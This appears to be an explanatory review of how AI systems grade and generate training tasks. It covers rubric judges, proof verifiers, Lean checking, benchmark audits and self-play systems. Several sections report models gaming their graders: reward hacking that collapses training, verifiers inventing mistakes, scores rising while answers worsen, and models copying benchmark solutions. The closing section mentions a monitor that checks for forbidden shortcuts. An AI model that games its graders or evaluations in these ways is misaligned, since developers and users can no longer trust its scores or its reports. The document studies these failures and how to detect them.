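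For a question about whether plastic microbeads in artificial turf cause permanent lung damage, an early rubric required the answer to mention the lack of long-term studies. A rubric from a later round also required the size of the released particles and the fraction small enough to reach the lungs' air sacs. A judge can check the later criterion much more precisely, but only if the search found the right figures.

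An AI system can search for known facts that a solution to a frontier problem must be consistent with, but the search can't provide the discovery needed to solve the problem. Grading criteria based on the search might also penalise a correct solution for contradicting the accepted view.

Mei and colleagues, from Fudan University and the company Xiaohongshu, tested who should write the rubrics. They gave the same 8-billion-weight model the same kind of training and changed only whether the rubrics came from existing benchmarks, GPT-5, Google's Gemini, or the model itself. In the last case, the model wrote rubrics, trained on them, and then wrote the rubrics for the next round.

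Three of the six tests are research tasks, such as writing a report from many sources, and the other three are multiple-choice exams with answer keys. The table shows the average for each group.

| Source of the criteria | Research tasks | Exams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Existing benchmark rubrics | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
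| The model itself, first round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The model itself, third round | 49.4 | 73.0 |

The self-written rubrics gave the best exam results. This is fairly strong evidence of a real gain, because the exams are graded against an answer key rather than by a judge who might be lenient. The self-written rubrics did worse than the other three sources on the research tasks, which need rubrics most because they have no answer key. The benchmark rubrics had an advantage on those tasks because they resemble the criteria used in the tests. The result is mixed by the standard of the second milestone. Criteria written by GPT-5 and Gemini matched the existing ones overall, but the small model's own criteria matched them only on the exams.

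The repeated rounds look like a small version of the sixth milestone, in which better grading trains a model that grades better still. But the exam average did not rise steadily, going from 72.8 to 71.4 and then to 73.0. In a control run, retraining the starting model with only the third round's rubrics gave nearly the same result, so the recovery came from the rubrics and not from the extra training.

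The researchers then kept training a 30-billion-weight model past the point where they would normally have stopped. In the fourth round its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth the training broke down, which they attribute to reward hacking. The share of scores close to 0 or 1 had already jumped from 5.4% in the second round to 19.5% in the third. They propose stopping when this share exceeds 15% and has more than doubled since the previous round. Because the process needs a stopping rule after two or three rounds, it is still some way from the sixth milestone.

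### A verifier that reads the argument

Rubrics work poorly for proofs. A proof can contain every expected step and still fail because one step is false, so the grader has to follow the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do this for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without giving it a correct solution to compare against.

The process began with people. The team, at DeepSeek, collected 17,503 contest problems from a mathematics website and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to write a critique ending in a score of its own. If the experts gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, its reward was

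$$1 - |s' - s|.$$

This left a loophole, because the verifier could correctly score a bad proof as 0 while reporting a mistake that was not there. So the mathematicians also rated a set of critiques, and the team used those ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported mistakes were real. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating removed the incentive to invent mistakes. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself gave those ratings.

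The verifier then became the grader for a third model, the one that writes proofs. This model had to add a critique and a score of its own work. If $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's own score, and $m$ the rating of the writer's critique, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the model presents it as perfect. The same proof earns 0.24 if the model scores it 0 and correctly explains why, and a sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns some reward for admitting a flaw, and more for finding and fixing it.

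As the proofs improved, the remaining mistakes became subtler and the experts needed more time to label them. The team gradually automated this work. In the final version:

1. The verifier reads each proof many times independently.
2. When a reading reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring readings hold up, the proof gets that lowest score.
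4. If no reading finds a genuine fault, the proof gets 1.
5. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

Shao and colleagues write that this process "replaced human annotation entirely" in their last two training iterations. Before then, experts had labelled the first proofs and critiques, and later proofs with the help of AI critiques. The team reports that quality checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but gives no figure. An error would do the most damage at the fourth step, because a proof with a mistake that every reading misses becomes an example of a perfect proof in the next round of training.

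Mathematicians also assessed the final results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computing to do this, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, writing 64 critiques of each proof, and then revising the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work.

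The fourth milestone requires this kind of outside confirmation, but here it was on contest problems with known solutions. People wrote the scoring rules, which places DeepSeekMath-V2 at the first milestone. It is still an unusually advanced case, because the next verifier learned to judge from labels based on AI verdicts. An expert can read a rubric and object to one of its criteria, but this verifier's standard is partly in its weights, where nobody can read it.

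### Formal proof as a grader

A proof assistant such as Lean uses software to check every step of a proof, so no reader has to be trusted. In training, an accepted proof would score 1 and anything else 0. There is no judge model, so a persuasive style can't raise the score.

The weak point is the translation of the conjecture into Lean's language. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator leaves out "greater than 2", a model can immediately disprove the statement, since 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the disproof because it is valid for the statement as written, and the model would get full marks without resolving the actual conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century. Catching such an error takes a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean's language.

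A formal proof also takes more work to write than an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture. The disproof took 18 pages of prose, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model that has found a correct proof may therefore still score 0 because writing it out formally would take too much work. The method hardly applies outside mathematics, because a theory of why a material superconducts, for example, does not follow from axioms.

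### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark built on this kind of grading. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each conjecture had to be one whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

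The grading has two parts, and the first is the Lean statement of each conjecture. Fifty came from a library of formal statements that Google DeepMind maintains, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. At the launch on 1 September, Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that these statements might contain errors. Bloom has since reviewed each one to confirm that it matches the original problem.

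The second part is a program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean. It accepts the model's submission only if it proves exactly the trusted statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's own check. Comparator runs in a sealed environment separate from the one where the model works, and its designers built it to withstand attempts to cheat.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces the benchmark and reports results for five models. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving two problems, and the other four solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

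By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the additional solutions came from a single OpenAI release, not from Epoch AI's own tests.

None of this reaches a milestone. AI wrote about a quarter of the formal statements, but a person chose the problems and reviewed the statements, and a conventional program did the checking. The scores also measure finished models rather than train them. The benchmark could still help establish the fourth milestone. Someone could give an AI verifier the prose versions of the attempted solutions and compare its verdicts with Comparator's rulings on the formal versions.

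Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a companion set of open problems, for which a custom-built program tests each proposed solution. This works when the solution is an object that a computer can examine, such as a curve with a particular property. Mathematicians have to design both the problems and the grading programs, even though they cannot solve the problems themselves. Epoch AI describes this work as labour-intensive.

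### 722 manuscripts and not enough readers

The many Erdős solutions were part of a release on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company posed roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed a fixed procedure that used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said it had expanded these evaluations because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. That left it short of hard problems with known answers.

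An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented only ten results. The October release gave mathematicians far more to check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the October release's main results had a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, around 215 main results depend on prose that someone has to read. Someone has to read the formalised results too, because Lean can't establish whether a result is new or interesting.

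Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. The problems were found after publication, by an internal audit according to OpenAI's account in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, or by outside experts according to later coverage.

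Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but experts had not read them all, so the true error rate may be higher. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, and warned that mathematicians would take time to accept the work.

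Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published on 29 November, almost two months after the release, still puts the formalised share at about 42%. It also reports that OpenAI had corrected more manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. The clearest sign of progress is Epoch AI's list of solved Erdős problems, which links to OpenAI's Lean proofs but covers only a small part of the release.

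Lean therefore graded part of this work and human readers are slowly grading the rest, so the manuscripts do not reach the fourth milestone, however many turn out to be right. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes them as the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. If an AI grader helped select them, the release could become the best available test of AI grading on frontier problems. For that, OpenAI would need to publish the grader's verdicts on all roughly 4,000 attempts, and mathematicians would need to rule on a random sample. Sutherland has already asked the company for part of that record, the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

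## How does grading written by AI go wrong, and how would anyone notice?

Frontier problems are hard to grade partly because most attempted solutions are wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, of which 1% are right, and a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The grader accepts 95 of the 100 right answers but also 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so a developer that trained on its verdicts would reward about five wrong answers for every right one.

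More generally, if a share $p$ of the attempts is right, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

When half the attempts are right, as they might be on homework problems, 95% of the answers this grader accepts are right. To keep that share at 95% when only 1% of attempts are right, it could accept no more than about one in 2,000 wrong answers. To be 95% confident that a grader was that strict, a developer would need to test it on about 6,000 answers known to be wrong and see it reject all of them.

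The 1% is an assumption, but real figures can be nearly as low. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems on Epoch AI's standard budget, and at that rate 37% of the answers the grader accepted would be right. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* describes First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from February 2026. AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers found only two correct. Newer models would probably do better on those ten, but frontier problems get harder as models improve, so a grader working on them always faces problems that the models mostly get wrong.

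### Two graders, one blind spot

How much a second grader helps depends on how many of the first grader's mistakes it repeats. If it has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it passes about 90 of the 95 right answers that the first grader passed and only 25 of the 495 wrong ones. About 78% of the answers that pass both graders are then right. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it passes all 590 answers and the share that are right stays at 16%. If it passes half of the 495 wrong answers instead of 25, the share is only 27%.

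A model and a grader built from it learned from the same text and have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the model writes a false step because it resembles many true ones, a copy of the model will probably accept the step too. A model that checks its own work also corrects the mistakes it notices before submitting an answer, so the remaining mistakes are ones it missed. Training can make this worse, because answers with errors that the grader catches become rarer and answers with errors that it misses become more common. The 5% in the calculation may therefore rise as training goes on.

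Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured a rise of this kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a model with 7 billion weights on medical and science questions, using the same rubrics with either a fairly weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and had three leading models from different companies judge whether it deserved that credit.

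With the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine early in training and 65% by the end. In science the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, so a better grader kept these errors from becoming more common but did not eliminate them.

The two graders made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met one half of a two-part criterion, credited claims it only hinted at, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the mix was nearly the same. Graders that are lenient about the same things are unlikely to make independent errors, though the similar mix doesn't prove that these two misjudged the same answers. All five graders that Mahmoud and colleagues considered for training were more likely to wrongly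 accept a criterion than to wrongly reject one.

Two graders that use the same underlying model can still make different errors. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked one small model for written verdicts and also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read verdicts from the model's internal activity. Over 4,518 marks, the errors overlapped modestly, with the written verdict wrong on half of the marks the probe got wrong and on 39% of those it got right. But the probe had learned from labels by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that also supplied the reference marks, so the two methods were less closely related than two copies of one model would be.

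### Higher scores, worse answers

A medical experiment shows most clearly what training on a flawed score does to a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights on automatically generated rubrics, adding up the points for each criterion met. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the ones used in training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that practising doctors had agreed on, which the researchers had kept out of training.

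One of the doctors' criteria is that the answer should state an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. The researchers also had two AI judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time, and the other judge preferred it 94% of the time.

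*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to the way points are added up. In a simple sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the correct decision about whether to call an ambulance, and a small model can produce the reminder far more reliably. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless rewording caused.

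On criteria kept out of training, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, a gain the researchers can't fully explain. An AI model also marked the answers against the doctors' criteria, so these figures still depend on its judgement. A judge from the same family as the training grader also found a decline in medicine, but a smaller one.

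### Agreement with people

Researchers usually test an AI grader by comparing its marks with those of human graders. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their three panel models had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 against human marks in medicine and science, within the range of agreement between human graders. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to criteria that the answers meet and those they miss. In a smaller check, members of Xie's team reviewed 600 of GPT-4o's marks and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

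These figures are for marks on rubrics. Proofs are harder to grade because a single false step can invalidate them, and the DeepSeekMath-V2 paper gives no agreement figure for its automatic proof labels. A grader that matches people on 80% or 90% of rubric marks could still be much too lenient on the proofs in the opening calculation.

High agreement on a fixed set of answers also doesn't guarantee a useful training signal, because training changes the model's answers. Xie and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-weight model in the same way with different graders, and the table compares three of those graders. GPT-4o supplied the reference marks and the final scores, both on a scale where 1 is perfect.

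| Grader | Agreement on fixed answers | Average reward late in training | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on a 1.7-billion-weight model | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
| Probe on an 8-billion-weight model | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts from an 8-billion-weight model | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The 8-billion-weight probe agreed best with the reference marks but trained the weakest model. In the late sample the researchers examined, it gave almost everything a perfect score, so training had almost no information about which answers were better. The written verdicts agreed with the reference marks much less often but trained a better model because they still distinguished between answers.

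The experiment used only 100 final test questions and one training run per grader, so the exact ranking could change. But it shows that AI grading can work. In a blind comparison, annotators from the research team preferred the answers of the model trained with the smaller probe in 72 of 100 cases and those of the untrained model in 6.

### Human graders make mistakes too

AI grading should be compared with real human grading, which is often bad. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, graded by running tests on the model's code. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found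 serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed.

The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct code for missing a detail the task had not asked for. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the task description did not mention. Human engineers found these flaws. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt other models and find out whether they had already seen the tasks. All the models tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions.

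OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that AI systems did much more of the work this time. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. A parallel review by engineers, with five assigned to each of the 286 tasks, identified 249.

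The agents' main weakness was failing to notice tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the process using agents. A grader with the same weakness would be dangerous in training because it would reward incomplete work. Both reviews relied on the initial AI filter, so they could not find flaws in the 445 tasks it cleared. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

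OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so at least ten percentage points must have come from broken ones. Some of those tasks may have had tests that were too lenient, and some models may have known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

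Even mathematics problems with definite answers can have poor answer keys. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across all tiers of FrontierMath, together 42% of the original 350. Earlier estimates had put the error rate at 7–10%, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models largely unchanged, so the original benchmark was better at comparing models than at measuring their ability.

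AI systems clearly helped find the errors in SWE-bench Pro, although a researcher made the final decisions. Their role in correcting FrontierMath is less certain. Tech Jack Solutions describes the review as AI-assisted, but Epoch AI's list of changes does not explain how the errors were found. Finding errors in a benchmark contributes to evaluation, even when AI systems write none of the questions, because it changes what every later score means.

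### Signs that a score no longer measures quality

The most useful warning sign is a widening gap between the score used as the training reward and the score from a grader not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes measuring this gap every 20 training steps by having the training grader and a stronger model from another family mark the same answers. If the training grader's average score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while the stronger model's stays at 0.70, the gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. A constant gap may only mean that one grader is more lenient, but a growing one suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training grader rather than to give better answers. A second measure is the share of criteria that the training grader marks as met and the stronger model marks as unmet.

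The outside grader can be wrong too. In the science part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one AI judge picked the untrained model's answers in 1% of comparisons and another picked them in 90%. An auditor who had used only one of these judges could have confidently reached the wrong conclusion. When outside graders disagree this much, experts need to check a sample of the answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign that requires no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learned the rubric's requirements, the two probabilities converged. This measure rose and fell with the panel's scores during training, and with the weak grader it stopped improving partway through while the training score kept rising. It can therefore help developers decide when to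 stop training, but calculating it requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

Such methods are easier to test when the researchers know what is wrong with the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build known biases into a judge so that they can identify when a model begins to exploit those biases. They then test whether an AI agent can spot that moment from the training records. This is a good way to compare detectors, but a detector that finds planted biases may miss biases the researchers didn't anticipate.

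People outside the company usually have no training records, but they can look for signs in released models, such as longer answers. In the medical experiment, models wrote answers four times as long after training. Length alone proves little, because a harder question may need a longer answer. Outsiders can also compare a new model's answers with its predecessor's without a rubric, and check whether experts like the new ones as much as one would expect from the company's scores.

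For mathematical results, outsiders can compare the written proof with the version that Lean checked. OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, readers had gained unwarranted confidence in the written proof from a valid check of a different one.

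Corrections are another visible sign, especially when one mistake affects several results. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October came from a group without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Infobae's source that he was not surprised that one error spread through several papers, and that the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Outsiders can't check work for mistakes when a company withholds it. OpenAI has announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but has not released its 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them.

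### Would better rubrics solve the problem?

Supporters of rubrics argue that these failures can be repaired because people can read the criteria, find the one that rewards bad behaviour and change it. Shan and Shao contrast this with a single score from a model trained on human preferences, which comes without an explanation. The editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the case for rubrics, since it revealed the faulty incentive before the researchers had trained anything.

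Their remedy was to sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. They also added conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the trained model's score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, and its score on the detailed criteria also rose. *Rubric Dropout* instead proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training. Using a better grader also helps. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model kept improving on HealthBench when trained with the stronger grader, but later lost a quarter of its gains when trained with the weaker one.

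But 36.8 is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this a trade-off, because the untrained model gave cautious answers that missed most of the detailed requirements. Yet a model trained to imitate example answers from the same collection scored 66.3 on the doctors' criteria and did about as well on the detailed ones, though its score on a medical exam fell. Developers can't train a model this way on frontier problems, because there are no solved examples to imitate.

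Researchers also disagree about what needs fixing. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults. Even with their strong grader, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to how points are combined. In medicine, grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. In science it recovered much less, and the researchers also had to rewrite the criteria, so both explanations seem partly right.

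Medicine suits these repairs because doctors already know which decisions matter most. The designers could group criteria around established steps, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. On a frontier problem, a model could keep revising the rubric as it learns, but Shan and Shao warn that changing the model and its criteria together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Regrouping criteria also doesn't help a grader judge whether every step of a proof is true.

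## Do AI systems also write their own training tasks and tests?

Someone has to supply problems of suitable difficulty for a model to train on and write the tests it takes after training. Language models can now do parts of both jobs. As with grading, the main difficulty is knowing whether the answer to a model-written problem is right.

### Why the problems should be neither easy nor impossible

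Researchers usually start with one language model and use it as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds.

The proposer's reward follows from the way reinforcement learning compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and a share $p$ of the attempts is correct. Each correct answer then gets $1-p$ and each wrong one gets $-p$, so the average size of the adjustment is

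$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

The adjustment is zero when the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail, and largest when half succeed. A problem the solver gets right five times in ten produces almost three times as much adjustment as one it gets right once in ten.

Two systems turn this idea into different rewards. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the proposer a reward of $1-p$, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. They describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely gets right. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use $1 - 2|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Their system has no answer key, so $p$ is the share of attempts that match the solver's most common answer.

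| Successful attempts out of 10 | Size of adjustment | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero can reward very hard problems because it has a reliable way of finding their answers. In R-Zero, a question that produces ten different answers may be badly worded rather than hard.

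### When a code interpreter supplies the answers

Absolute Zero's problems are about short computer programs. One program might sort a list and remove duplicates, so the input 3, 1, 3 gives the output 1, 3. The solver has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

For the first two kinds of exercise, the model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. For the third, the model takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a short description. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain packages that could harm the computer, or give different outputs when run twice. The model may still write dull problems, but it can't supply wrong answers because Python computes them.

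Zhao and colleagues tested this on a coding version of Qwen2.5, an openly released model, with 7 billion weights. Its average score across coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the score of the best comparable model trained on problems curated by people. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs.

Larger coding models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. On tests resembling the training exercises, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps while the other two kept improving. Llama 3.1, a model from another family, gained less. It improved by 3.2 points when trained on problems it wrote itself, compared with 4.5 points under an existing method that uses curated problems.

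"Zero data" refers only to the practice problems. The starting model had already learned to read and write code. People chose the three kinds of exercise, designed the rewards and listed the forbidden packages. They supplied one example program, which returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues write that the model could have started without it.

Absolute Zero reaches the third milestone for small models, because the model writes both the problems and the programs that check the answers. When the solver proposes an input, for instance, Python runs the model-written program to see whether it produces the required output. These problems can be extremely hard. A program that multiplies two large prime numbers is easy to run, but finding the primes from their product may be practically impossible. However, the method only works when a program can check the answer, so it can't test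 a new theory in physics or a proof written in ordinary prose.

### When the model votes on the answers

R-Zero, from the Chinese company Tencent and three American universities, does without the interpreter. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver, and trains them in turn. In each round:

1. Training rewards the Challenger for mathematics questions that divide the Solver's answers, with a penalty for questions that resemble one another.
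2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
3. The most common answer becomes the reference answer.
4. The system keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the reference.
5. The Solver trains on those questions, scoring 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise.

A split vote marks a question as useful for training but also makes the winning answer less trustworthy. To measure how often the votes were right, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the percentages in the table are approximate. The table also shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 models of three sizes. The vote check used the largest of the three.

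| Round | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 16.77 | 32.71 | 42.58 | |
| 1 | 27.39 | 39.19 | 48.06 | 79% |
| 2 | 27.15 | 39.20 | 48.44 | 69% |
| 3 | 25.05 | 37.03 | 49.07 | 63% |
| 4 | 25.15 | 38.27 | 46.52 | |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model gained 5.5 points in that round and only one more over the next two, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. They consider the worsening labels a potential bottleneck, though the experiment doesn't show that bad labels caused the fall in scores.

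The labels became less accurate partly because the questions became harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Comparing successive Solvers on the same questions is a better test of whether the grading improves, since their answers become the next reference answers. The three Solvers answered 59%, 57% and 61% of the first round's questions correctly. With only 200 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

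R-Zero therefore reaches the third milestone, again only with small models, but provides no good evidence for the sixth. Its problems can still be useful alongside human ones. The 4-billion-weight model scored 2.35 points higher when trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems than when trained on the human-labelled problems alone.

### Do later systems keep improving?

Newer systems apply the same approach to other kinds of task. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions for a model that answers by searching for information. The paper claims that the trained model can match or beat strong models that learned from curated questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) needs pictures as well as questions, so it adds a coder that writes programs to draw the pictures. The paper reports gains across a wide range of image-reasoning tests. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.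 *LongZero* (2026) covers reasoning over long texts and also lists extensions to games and agents.

All of these would count towards the third milestone where the model supplies the checks as well as the problems. But success on more kinds of task doesn't mean that another round of training would help. R-Zero's results, the clearest evidence on that question, level off and then fall. Results with the self-written rubrics that Mei and colleagues tested followed a similar pattern and collapsed after the third round. An outside check such as Python removes one cause of decline, wrong answers, but the proposer could still run out of useful problems.

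### Agents that design training for other models

In the systems above, people designed the training procedure and the model supplied the problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, let AI agents design the training as well. The study, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, covered ten alignment failures, meaning ways a model behaves badly even though it may be able to do better. They include sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception and revealing private information.

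The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to repair smaller, openly released models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. An agent reads the results so far and describes a new training method in a short paper.
2. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
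3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and the agent shares the result with the others.

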